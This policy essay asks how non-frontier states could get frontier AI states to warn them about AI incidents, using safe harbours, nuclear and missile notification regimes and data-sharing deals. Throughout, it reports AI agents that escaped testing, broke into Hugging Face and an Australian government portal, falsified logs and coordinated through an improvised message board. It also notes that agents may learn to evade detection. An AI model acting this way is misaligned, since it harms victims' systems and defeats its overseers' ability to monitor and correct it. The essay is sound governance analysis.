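The rule on records would have to apply to what people did, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs by themselves. Victims should also keep their right to compensation, so that a hospital that has to rebuild its network doesn't bear the cost because its government promised not to punish the company responsible.

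Near misses need separate treatment. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to share them voluntarily, and it warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a formal duty to report. Its members would benefit from fewer compulsory reports, but the argument is sound because a near miss has harmed nobody and outsiders are unlikely to discover it.

Someone also has to decide whether a report qualifies. A minister would face pressure to refuse protection after an embarrassing incident, and the regulator that imposes fines would have a conflict of interest. An independent official could issue provisional protection on the day the first notice arrives and withdraw it only if the developer had lied or an exclusion applied. The developer's lawyers would then know during the incident whether the report was provisionally protected. For a warning between governments, the two states could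 agree in advance not to assign blame in public until a joint technical panel had established the facts. The panel would need a deadline, or the state that gave the warning could postpone blame indefinitely by disputing the evidence.

### Australia's proposed protections

Australia already has a weaker version of a safe harbour for ordinary cyberattacks. An organisation can report an attack to the National Cyber Security Coordinator or the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Under the 2024 "limited use" rules, government bodies may not use the information it volunteers against it in civil or regulatory action. But the rules give the organisation no immunity for the incident itself. Mondaq's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Disclosure* explains that regulators can still obtain the same information through their existing powers, and that law enforcement remains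 free to act.

The rules also serve organisations affected by an attack. In the Medicare case, Services Australia was the affected organisation, while OpenAI was responsible for the intruder. The government's rapid review, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, recommended exploring protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections" for AI developers and others. The government accepted the recommendation, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's announcement of the new AI law did not mention such protections. HeadTopics reported that companies which report on time were "expected to receive some protection from penalties", but this was not a settled policy.

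The parliamentary committee's October letter dealt with information that companies volunteer. According to Piper Alderman, its final report would also stop regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies are required to give certain authorities, though regulators could still investigate independently. This matters because protection for volunteered information covers very little once reporting is compulsory. But a regulator that has read a report knows what to investigate, so a company may doubt how independent the later investigation will be.

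OpenAI did not report promptly, but so far it has received much of what a safe harbour would offer. It is not expected to face criminal penalties, and accounts of the affair describe no ban on its products. A safe harbour attracts companies only if those outside it are treated worse, and in Australia that depends on whether the new regulator is willing to use its powers.

### Who could break the promise?

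Public anger may make restraint impossible even for a government that sincerely intended it. In the H1N1 pandemic, 47 states imposed barriers that the WHO had said would not stop the disease. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) argues that they did so as political cover against losing support at home. A government would be equally tempted to ban a foreign chatbot after a breach of hospital records, since voters would see the ban immediately. A promise of silence is unlikely to hold after an incident involving health records. Albanese considered the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, yet he raised it at the United Nations two weeks after OpenAI's email.

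A minister's assurance to a foreign government does not stop a victim from suing. Australia's Digital Duty of Care law, which takes effect in late 2027, covers AI chatbots and lets Australians sue platforms that breach it, according to *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), a digest from ASPI, a Canberra think tank. The law concerns harm to users of online services, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into a government portal. Where it does apply, a promise by the AI regulator would not by itself protect the company from lawsuits. Parliament can limit liability by statute, which is slower than a ministerial letter but much harder to withdraw in a crisis.

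Parliaments can also force governments to disclose secrets. The Australian government tabled its emails about the Medicare breach in parliament 74 days after OpenAI's notice, at one senator's request. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, also obtained the notice, according to Information Age. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the government kept the full rapid review secret, and that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Officials can evidently keep a document secret when they want to and the law gives them grounds.

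A narrow promise is easier to believe than a broad one. The government receiving a warning could promise to keep technical details secret for 30 days, apart from a closed briefing for a parliamentary committee. This would give engineers time to patch without asking a democracy to hide an incident permanently, and the government could still tell hospitals and utilities what to look for. States could also borrow from Article 43 of the International Health Regulations and require any government that bans a developer's products after a warning to publish its reasons within 48 hours and set a date for review. The Omicron travel bans suggest that this rule would not stop a frightened government from imposing a ban, but it might shorten the ban.

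### Would forgiveness make incidents more likely?

A company that expects forgiveness may spend less on preventing the next incident, which is a good objection to full immunity. If a developer can let an agent escape, report it by email within two days and pay nothing, the threat of a fine no longer gives it a reason to build a better test environment.

Reducing the penalty for companies that report weakens their incentive to prevent incidents much less than promising not to punish them. Suppose the fine for an incident is €100 million whether or not the company reports it, and an unreported incident has a 30% chance of being discovered. A developer that cares only about money conceals the incident, because its expected fine is then €30 million. If the law cuts the fine to €25 million for prompt reporters, the developer reports and the victim gets a warning. The developer's expected fine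 falls only from €30 million to €25 million, so it has almost as much reason as before to prevent an incident. The incentive weakens more for a conscientious developer that would have reported anyway, because its expected fine falls from €100 million to €25 million.

The law can also punish carelessness separately from the incident. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) describes a proposed "failure to prevent" offence that would do this. A regulator could protect the contents of an incident report and still prosecute a company whose test environment had no working barriers, if it proved this from inspections or other evidence. Developers would then have reason both to prevent incidents and to report them quickly.

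The less likely discovery is, the larger the discount has to be. If the chance of discovery were 5%, a purely self-interested developer would report only if the reduced fine were below €5 million. A fine that small would hardly deter anyone, but the full fine wasn't deterring that developer either, because it expected a 95% chance of escaping punishment.

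## Would membership and legitimacy bring warnings?

Membership in an international body and legitimacy matter to governments, while promises of leniency mostly matter to companies. Membership brings benefits that outsiders don't get, such as shared data or a vote on common rules. Legitimacy means that many states accept a government's conduct as proper, which makes it easier for that government to win votes and lead negotiations. A body's members can refuse an application, but no single state can withhold legitimacy in the same way, because it depends on the separate judgements of dozens of governments, many of which have their own reasons to please Washington or Beijing.

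Small states can offer more in legitimacy than in trade, because 50 of them voting together have influence at the UN even if they buy little AI. Two older agreements, on missile launches and nuclear accidents, suggest how well such offers can work.

### Launch notices for countries without missiles

In November 2002, 93 states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement against the spread of ballistic missiles. Its members, now 145, promise to announce missile tests and space launches in advance so that nobody mistakes one for an attack. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a notice should include the rocket's general class, launch area, planned direction and launch window. Members post their notices on a restricted website that Austria manages, so outsiders can't read them.

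Members also declare their missile and space policies every year. Those without rockets can use a simplified "nil form" (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022, *The HCoC at Twenty*). Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which joined in 2020, can therefore read missile powers' launch notices in return for submitting a form and supporting the code. Non-frontier states would like a similar arrangement for AI, in which they receive warnings despite having few to give.

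The two largest missile powers have been unreliable members. The United States signed in 2002 but sent no launch notices until 2010, because it first wanted to finish a separate notification system with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in January 2008. It complained that some members weren't sending them and that other members had refused to make them more optional, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*. France, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and Britain were among the states that did send notices. In 2010 the United States promised to announce its civilian space launches and "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, as Fox News' *US agrees to notify other nations before launching ballistic missiles, satellites* reported. It apparently hoped that Russia would resume its notices in return.

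Throughout this period of more than two years, Washington and Moscow kept notifying each other under a 1988 bilateral agreement but did not notify the code's other members. The US-China channel could similarly lead the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents and leave out other states.

The other members had no means of penalising either power. The code's text, reproduced by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, requires consensus among the members present for every decision, so a state that stops notifying can block its own suspension. Foreign officials told Arms Control Today that they expected other members to keep sending notices, so Russia would lose nothing by stopping. A club that wanted to trade membership for AI warnings would need a rule that automatically suspends the access of a member that stops sending them, or at least denies that member a vote on its suspension.

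Outsiders can't easily tell whether compliance has improved since. Maitre and Meyzonnade call the record of states with missiles or space launchers "perfectly satisfactory", but they were writing for an EU-funded project that supports the code. Alberque and colleagues think open sources can't show whether Russia or the United States complies, because the notices are confidential. The code also has no system for verifying the notices and sets no deadline for sending them.

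Even if states announced every launch, that would be little evidence that they would warn others of AI incidents, because a state gives up so little by announcing a launch. Other powers' satellites will probably detect the rocket anyway, and the state has its own reason to prevent a misunderstanding. Suppose that p is 0.95, L is 4 and C is 1 in the condition for warning, A + p(B + L) > C. The left side is then 3.8 even if A and B are both zero, so the state would announce its launch without any benefit from membership. An AI laboratory's failure is much easier to hide than a launch, and more embarrassing to admit.

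A launch notice also concerns something the sender has planned. An escaped AI agent would be much more like an accidental launch than a scheduled test. India and Pakistan have agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but not cruise missile tests, and in 2007 they signed an agreement on accidents with nuclear weapons. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace. India did not use its hotlines to alert Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident 48 hours later at a press conference.

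### India and the missile suppliers

India subscribed to the Hague Code in June 2016, shortly before it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of countries that coordinate their controls on exports of missile technology. MTCR members share information about sensitive sales and decide everything by consensus, so a new member gains both intelligence and a veto. Van Diepen (2022) recalls in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* that the United States had wanted since 1993 to admit more countries that accepted international non-proliferation standards. Subscribing to the code helped India look like such a country. The order of events is consistent with India trading openness for membership, but it doesn't prove that membership depended on subscribing to the code.

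China has had a different experience. In 2002 it promised to follow the MTCR's export guidelines voluntarily, partly to gain acceptance and reassure Western governments. Members have nevertheless blocked its entry because they consider its enforcement inconsistent, and their refusal has not led China to comply fully.

The MTCR could attract India because its members included the main suppliers of missile technology. In AI, the technology that outsiders want is in the United States and China, so a club of non-frontier states would have to offer some other benefit that a frontier state lacks.

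Van Diepen, a former US official, also describes a danger in making membership too attractive. Early drafts of the Hague Code emphasised incentives for countries that gave up ballistic missiles. The drafters reduced these to a line saying that members "may wish to consider" cooperation, because they feared that a state with a dangerous missile programme would join, collect the benefits and present its membership as approval. An AI club could face the same problem if a government cited its membership as evidence that its laboratories were safe. Membership should therefore depend on the warnings a state gives, and the club should say publicly that it has not approved anyone's models.

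### The duty to warn of nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 only after Sweden had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect the following month. It now has 136 parties, according to a summary of the convention by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

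The convention creates a legal duty, unlike the Hague Code. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. It must tell them what happened, when and where, and then supply further information to help them limit the harm. Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all times, which would have helped Australia when OpenAI emailed about Medicare.

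Two features of the duty would suit AI particularly well. It covers accidents at facilities belonging to companies under the state's jurisdiction, so a government can't excuse its silence by blaming a private firm. It also applies before anyone abroad is harmed, unlike most reporting duties under California's SB 53.

The convention leaves much optional. It sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for silence, and the state with the damaged reactor judges first whether a release could matter to its neighbours. States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would. Parties can also opt out of binding dispute settlement. The IAEA's list of reservations shows that the Byelorussian Soviet republic, which had received much of Chernobyl's fallout, provisionally accepted the duty to warn from the day it signed but refused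 compulsory arbitration.

Serious accidents are rare, so the record of compliance is short. Japan kept the IAEA informed after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which it could not have concealed. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, and measurements pointed to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident at one of its plants was responsible, and no government is known to have given notice under the convention. The concentrations that reached most of Europe were too low to harm health, so even a state that knew the source could have argued that the duty did not apply. An AI developer's government could use the same argument about an agent that read only file names.

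States with nuclear reactors accepted the duty to warn partly because each was also downwind of another state's reactors. Similar mutual exposure gives the United States and China a reason to warn each other about AI. It is much less help to countries without frontier laboratories, such as Australia, because they have no frontier systems of their own to give warnings about in return.

Legitimacy probably mattered too. After Chernobyl, refusing even to promise a warning would have looked indefensible. Wilkinson and colleagues include the disaster among the crises that made governments accept rules they had previously resisted. In its recommendations on AI crises, Chatham House advises states to have draft agreements ready before the next such moment. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which diplomats had drafted years before enough governments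 would adopt it. Non-frontier states could draft an AI notification convention now, using the nuclear one as a model, and wait for an incident bad enough to make refusing to sign hard to defend.

### What the AI bodies can withhold

Three existing international bodies and one that China has proposed might serve as the club. None of the existing three requires a government to warn another about an AI incident.

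| Body | What it does | What a frontier state gets | Can others withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Joint tests and research on how to evaluate models | Test methods and colleagues' findings | Only findings they haven't published |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Experts assess the evidence, and governments discuss policy | An audience of all UN members | Hardly, because every member can take part |
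| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies publish answers about how they manage risks | One questionnaire that several governments recognise | Hardly, because the framework is voluntary and public |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed) | Would promote cooperation and wider access to AI | For China, members and a leading role | Yes, by declining to join |

The institutes' network is the most useful of these for warnings because its staff understand the technology and already work together. Its members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that the United States belongs "on paper" and that the network "is not designed for political action". Chatham House recommends giving it a formal role in crises, with rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries.

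CAISI, the American testing centre, has far less money than Britain's institute, so it could benefit from its partners' work. But Britain would be very reluctant to respond to a late warning by withholding a dangerous finding from the United States, so a threat to do so would not be credible. China was not a founding member of the network, so the members could still set terms for its entry. They would also have to persuade the United States to attend technical meetings with China.

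The UN bodies have the widest membership but the least they could withhold from a state that doesn't share warnings. Wilkinson and colleagues say the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI and generally can't override the wishes of sovereign states on technology. The G7 framework is narrower and collects descriptions of a company's normal practice. A company caught concealing an incident would lose only the credibility of its answers.

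China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization gives other countries the clearest opportunity to trade membership for warnings. Premier Li Qiang suggested the organization in July 2025, with headquarters probably in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to spread the benefits of AI to developing countries. China needs other countries to join for the organization to be worth leading, so Indonesia, Brazil or South Africa could refuse to join unless the founding charter obliged every member to warn others about incidents that might reach them. Beijing would know the terms long before an incident, and these governments could withhold their signatures until they were satisfied.

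States without frontier AI have the most leverage before they join the organisation. Few members would leave over one late warning if they were receiving computing power or training through it. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries want access to AI infrastructure more than safety rules. These countries may therefore prefer to ask for data centres rather than warnings.

Some non-frontier states could offer a meeting place. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for emergency talks, especially if the US-China meetings stall. By arranging the talks, a host learns that something has gone wrong, and perhaps what. Hosting might earn goodwill, but it is unlikely to change a decision about disclosure, because either power can find another venue.

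### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example of a dangerous model being shared with only a privileged group. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave access to a limited group of users, with priority for defensive cybersecurity. This access gave them an early warning of the model's capabilities.

Anthropic chose 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations to receive Claude Mythos. The US government also had access. Britain's AI Security Institute received the model too and published its test results that month, while European authorities had almost no view of it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to admit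 about 70 more organisations, citing security. It describes the British institute as the only recipient outside the United States at that point.

The European Commission asked Anthropic for access to Mythos for weeks without success, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May (The Parliament Magazine, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model and security briefings from its engineers. By early June, Anthropic had also offered the EU access. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would give the Mythos preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, if they met its security requirements (MLex, *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*, 2026).

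Ten days later, the US government showed how little this guaranteed by ordering Anthropic, under export control rules, to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected that it did not come from a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Some early users kept access to the older preview, and in late June the company restored Mythos 5 to a small set of approved customers.

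Membership of an international body does not explain which governments got access to the model. The EU had to wait while Britain tested it, although both belong to the same network of institutes. Britain had a testing team that Anthropic could use, and the US government trusted the British government. The EU's large market and new AI law may have helped it in the end. Competition may have helped too, since Anthropic's offer to the EU followed OpenAI's, but no account establishes why Anthropic changed its mind.

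The episode also shows the limits of offering membership, because in this case the frontier state and its companies decided who could join, and everyone else was seeking entry. Chatham House describes one response, alignment, in which a country offers American or Chinese companies public data, energy or preferential treatment in the hope of access. It warns that alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and the June order supports that warning. It prefers that middle powers bargain as a bloc, using the companies' need for trusting customers and stable systems as leverage. That might work on Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would not have stopped an export order that the company itself opposed.

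### Whose approval matters to Beijing and Washington?

If China values the approval of the global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) more than the United States values Europe's, offers of legitimacy should influence China more. China's response to the Hague Code gives this some support. Chinese officials object to the code because established missile powers wrote it and, they argue, neglected developing countries that want to launch satellites. They would rather discuss the subject at the UN, where every state has a voice. They would probably raise the same objection to an AI warning code drafted in London or Brussels without China's involvement.

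China's conduct over missile launches is less encouraging. The UN General Assembly endorsed the Hague Code in December 2020 by 176 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code*. A majority of that size must have included most of the global South, but China still hasn't joined the Code. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, its first such test there since 1980, it reportedly gave advance notice to the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that it got none. Alberque and colleagues think that fear of its neighbours' disapproval probably made China more open than usual, but the countries it is known to have told were mostly wealthy and well armed.

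In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile that came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed receiving notice, but the US State Department complained that it came only a few hours ahead and gave few details. On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries, including the Philippines, Palau and the Marshall Islands, called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, and Indonesia supported them. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political" and said that earlier voluntary notices did not bind his government (nonproliferation.eu, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026).

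China has accepted a binding duty to give notice where it faced a powerful neighbour. Most of its long-range missile tests head towards Russia, and in 2009 the two countries agreed to notify each other of such launches at least 24 hours in advance. They have extended the agreement to 2030. Each side may leave two of these launches unannounced each year. An AI agreement could include a similar exemption, because a government may be more willing to report most incidents if it can keep a few to itself. The exemption would have to exclude any incident still spreading in another country.

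Washington's record is no better. The United States sent no notices under the Hague Code during years when European allies were already sending them, and when it began, it seems to have had Russia in mind. Its one large concession to Europe on intelligence, over personal data, followed court rulings that threatened American companies' business. The evidence fits the view that Beijing cares more than Washington about how developing countries see it, at least in its speeches and its choice of forum. But when it comes to giving warnings, both governments have responded mainly to states that could hurt them.

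Approval may still influence how each frontier AI state designs a rule before any particular incident is at stake. Developing countries could help write an AI warning code from the start, which would remove Beijing's usual objection but make the drafting take longer. The Hague Code took three years even though a small group of like-minded countries controlled the text. Governments that signed the August statement can also press Washington. The United States has now said publicly that states in the path of a dangerous test deserve a day's notice, so Japan or Australia could ask it to apply that principle to AI tests that might reach their networks.

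## Would network data and detection bring warnings?

Computer networks keep records of their activity, called telemetry, such as who connected, which alarms went off and which malicious files turned up. Every state has some, even if it has no AI industry. A government can offer its telemetry to a frontier AI state in return for warnings. It can also use the data to discover incidents itself, which means a frontier state gains less by hiding them. In the condition for warning, A + p(B + L) > C, a trade adds to A or B, the benefits that a silent state might miss or lose, and detection raises p, the chance of being found out.

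### How Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at about 1.30 am on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, monitors at the gate of Forsmark, a nuclear power plant north of Stockholm, sounded an alarm as employees who had crossed open ground were leaving. The plant's reactors showed nothing unusual, but managers sent home everyone they didn't need and told the authorities.

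The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how quickly Swedish scientists worked out the radiation's likely cause and origin. The institute heard from Forsmark at around 10 am, and Finland and Denmark soon confirmed that their radiation levels had risen too. At 12.15 pm the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of air samplers to check that countries were obeying bans on nuclear tests. Its scientists analysed the latest filter from Stockholm, and the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident. Wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 pm the scientists had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

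Sweden's embassy in Moscow told Soviet officials that a severe nuclear accident had probably occurred. The officials denied it and still confirmed nothing when the Swedes asked again that afternoon, according to the Kyiv Post. Time magazine reported six hours of denials before a Moscow newsreader read out a four-sentence statement at 9 pm, almost three days after the explosion.

The Swedish alarms probably hurried this announcement, but they may not have caused it. The Soviet leadership discussed the accident that same Monday, and the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* translates the minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to issue a statement quickly. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, argued that "the Americans will notice" the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. Nobody in the published minutes mentions Forsmark. Dobrynin's remark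 still supports the case for detection, because he was a senior official arguing for openness on the ground that concealment would fail. He had American surveillance in mind, which few non-frontier states can match.

Detection prompted an admission that was of very little help. The four-sentence statement named the power station and said one reactor was damaged, but not how much radiation had escaped or where it was going. Soviet leaders did not fully know either. The first official report to reach them claimed the fire was out and nobody needed to leave the nearby city, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). If Moscow had warned Sweden on the first morning, it might have passed on the same false reassurance. The convention on nuclear accidents that followed calls for much more detail.

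### How OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, the victim and the developer each had records of only part of the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's investigation, as reported in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

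| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents moving through OpenAI's network, and staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
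| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity involving accounts and credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits it publicly |

Hugging Face had found the intrusion through its own telemetry. Its software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The company knew which credentials the intruder had touched, but not which model was behind the attack.

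OpenAI said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI (2026)). That is true of the activity in its own network, but OpenAI learned of the connection to Hugging Face's incident by talking to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison (2026)) reconstructs the exchange from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

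The case was therefore solved with a short list of stolen credentials, after thousands of log entries had not been enough. If the two companies had compared lists on 17 July, they might have found the answer three days earlier. By asking about the credentials, OpenAI also told the victim where the credentials had been, so OpenAI would have found it very hard to stay silent afterwards.

Governments outside the United States seem to have had no better information than the public. On 21 July Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, posted a notice about the attack, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), which relayed what Hugging Face had announced five days earlier.

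### Noticing an intrusion and tracing it

The chance that someone traces an incident, p, is the chance that the victim notices it multiplied by the chance that the victim can then identify the source. Suppose a victim notices 90% of intrusions but can identify the source of only a third of those. Then p is 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3. With the earlier invented values of 2 for A, 8 for B, 4 for L and 10 for C, the left side of the condition is 5.6, so the state conceals the incident. If the victim noticed every intrusion, the left side would rise only to 6. If it instead noticed 90% but could identify the source of 80% of those, p would be 0.72 and the left side 10.6, so the state would warn. Most security spending goes on noticing intrusions, but identifying their source matters more for getting states to warn.

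Small countries can raise p by pooling what they find. An agent that breaks into one network often tries others. If each victim has only a 10% chance of tracing it, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of ten victims succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 11 victims it is about 69%, which is just enough for the state in this example to warn. The chance is lower if every victim uses the same security software, because they will all miss the same things. Chatham House suggests that middle powers share information about threats through the network of AI safety institutes, and that they copy the groups in which security companies and governments already share such information.

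Fear of exposure gives a frontier state most reason to warn about incidents that victims would have uncovered anyway. It puts little pressure on the state when the victim has noticed nothing, which is when warnings are most valuable. Services Australia, for example, had apparently noticed nothing when OpenAI wrote about Medicare. Even when victims detect an incident themselves, a warning saves them time. Hugging Face stopped the intruder by itself, but it spent a week not knowing who was responsible or whether the attack would resume.

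A government also has to let others know that it can detect incidents, because the capability can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. But if it explains exactly what it looks for, a capable agent may learn to evade detection. The government could announce that it monitors its networks and publish examples of intrusions it has traced, while keeping its detection rules secret.

### Payment records in exchange for terrorism leads

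The closest existing model for a trade in data is the EU-US agreement on tracking terrorist finance. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records. At the time, SWIFT kept a full copy of its messages in the United States, so an American order was enough to obtain them. On 1 January 2010, SWIFT split its storage into European and American zones, and the United States needed Europe's agreement to keep its access to all the messages.

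The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement and approved a revised one in July 2010. It insisted that Europol, the EU's police agency, be able to block transfers, as Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking* recounts. The US Treasury now requests a batch of data about once a month, and SWIFT can release the data only after Europol confirms that the request is narrow enough. In return, European police and intelligence agencies can ask the Treasury to search the data for them, and the Treasury also passes on leads without being asked.

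The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) counted the leads Europe received between December 2018 and November 2021. European authorities made 508 requests and the Treasury answered all of them, although 202 searches found nothing. The answers contained 47,845 leads, and the Treasury sent another 10,884 without being asked, for a total of 58,729. Almost half of the leads from all the Treasury's searches went to Europol. Some helped investigators after an attack in Vienna, and others concerned fighters returning from Syria. The leads' quality is hard to judge from these numbers, however, and the Treasury complained that it often wasn't told whether its leads had been useful.

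Europe can withhold its side of this bargain. Europol could refuse a monthly request, and overseers in Washington, one of whom the Commission appoints, can block individual searches. They blocked 114 of 29,807 in those three years. Europe has more trouble checking whether the US does its part, because it can see whether the Treasury answers a request but not whether the Treasury found a lead and kept it. Fewer than a fifth of the leads were unrequested, and an incident warning is like one of those, because the recipient doesn't know that there is anything to ask about.

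Europe gained its bargaining power when a change in one company's computer system altered where the data was stored. A government that keeps its hospital and tax systems on American cloud services has less to offer, because American companies already hold many of the relevant records.

### Monitoring stations, radars and satellite tracking

The network that checks for nuclear tests has more than 300 stations, which detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. Host countries provide the sites, and the stations send their data to Vienna. Every state that has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can receive the data, so it is hard to withhold the results from any one of them. But a host can switch off its own station. After an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa in August 2019, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data for a time,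 and outsiders treated the missing data as a clue to what had happened.

Missile-warning sites are a more exclusive arrangement. Britain runs a radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire to detect ballistic missiles for both itself and the United States. Denmark lets the United States operate a similar radar at Pituffik in Greenland, and Australia hosts a joint facility at Pine Gap that receives signals from American missile-warning satellites. All three countries offer a location that the United States cannot easily replace. A host gets the most reliable warnings when its own people see the data first. British personnel read the Fylingdales radar, so the United States would find it hard to keep a warning from Britain. American personnel run the radar in Greenland, so Denmark depends more on the United States to pass warnings on.

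The United States also trades data about satellites and debris in orbit. By February 2023 it had 169 data-sharing agreements, including 33 with countries and intergovernmental bodies and 129 with companies (Breaking Defense's *SPACECOM expands allied, industry cooperation*, 2023). It needs partners because its own sensors don't see everything. Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, said he was "not happy" with what the United States could see in space and that it could not do the job alone (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sharing data to avoid collisions*). Small contributors have joined too. A Danish representative quoted by Air Force Reserve Command considered the partnership highly valuable for an emerging space nation, and U.S. Space Command signed up the Libre Space Foundation, which promotes open data about space.

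However, the US military sends basic collision alerts to almost everyone, including those without an agreement. It was sending safety data to 680 organisations, and it shares collision data even with China. It has a selfish reason to do so, since debris from a collision between two foreign satellites can hit American ones. Partners with an agreement may get better and more detailed data.

| Exchange | What the partner gives | What comes back | Could the warning be withheld? |
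|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist finance | Payment messages stored in Europe | Leads on suspects | Yes, if nobody has asked for it |
| Nuclear tests | Sites for monitoring stations | Data from the whole network | Hardly, because all signatories can receive it |
| Missile warning | Land, and sometimes staff | Notice of missile launches | Only where the host's staff can't see the data |
| Satellite tracking | Observations and planned manoeuvres | Collision alerts and finer data | In theory, but even China gets the alerts |

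In all of these exchanges, the danger comes mainly from terrorists, foreign missiles, another country's bomb test or a piece of debris, so the United States gives up little by sharing what it knows. It shares less when its own secrets are involved. The public catalogue of objects in orbit, for example, leaves out the paths of American spy satellites. The exchanges are therefore good evidence that states can get attack warnings about third parties in return for data, but much weaker evidence that they can get failure warnings, which would require the United States to report that an American laboratory was at fault.

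Satellite tracking does suggest a workable design for AI warnings. A frontier state could send a basic alert to every country an agent may have reached, and share the details, including credentials, network addresses and the files the agent left behind, only with countries that regularly share their own data. All the alerted countries would know to look for an intruder, and contributors would lose access to the details if they stopped sharing.

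### Which records would help to trace an AI agent?

A developer's government trying to trace a misbehaving agent would need a few kinds of records more than others. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching the credentials and accounts that software uses to log in to other software, because the July attack relied mostly on exposed credentials.

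| Record from the victim | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Credentials the intruder used | Whether the same ones appear in a laboratory's test records |
| Times and network addresses | Which cloud service or data centre the traffic came from |
| Malware samples and messages left behind | Whether several victims met the same group of agents |
| Alerts about failed attempts | How widely the agents searched before they got in |

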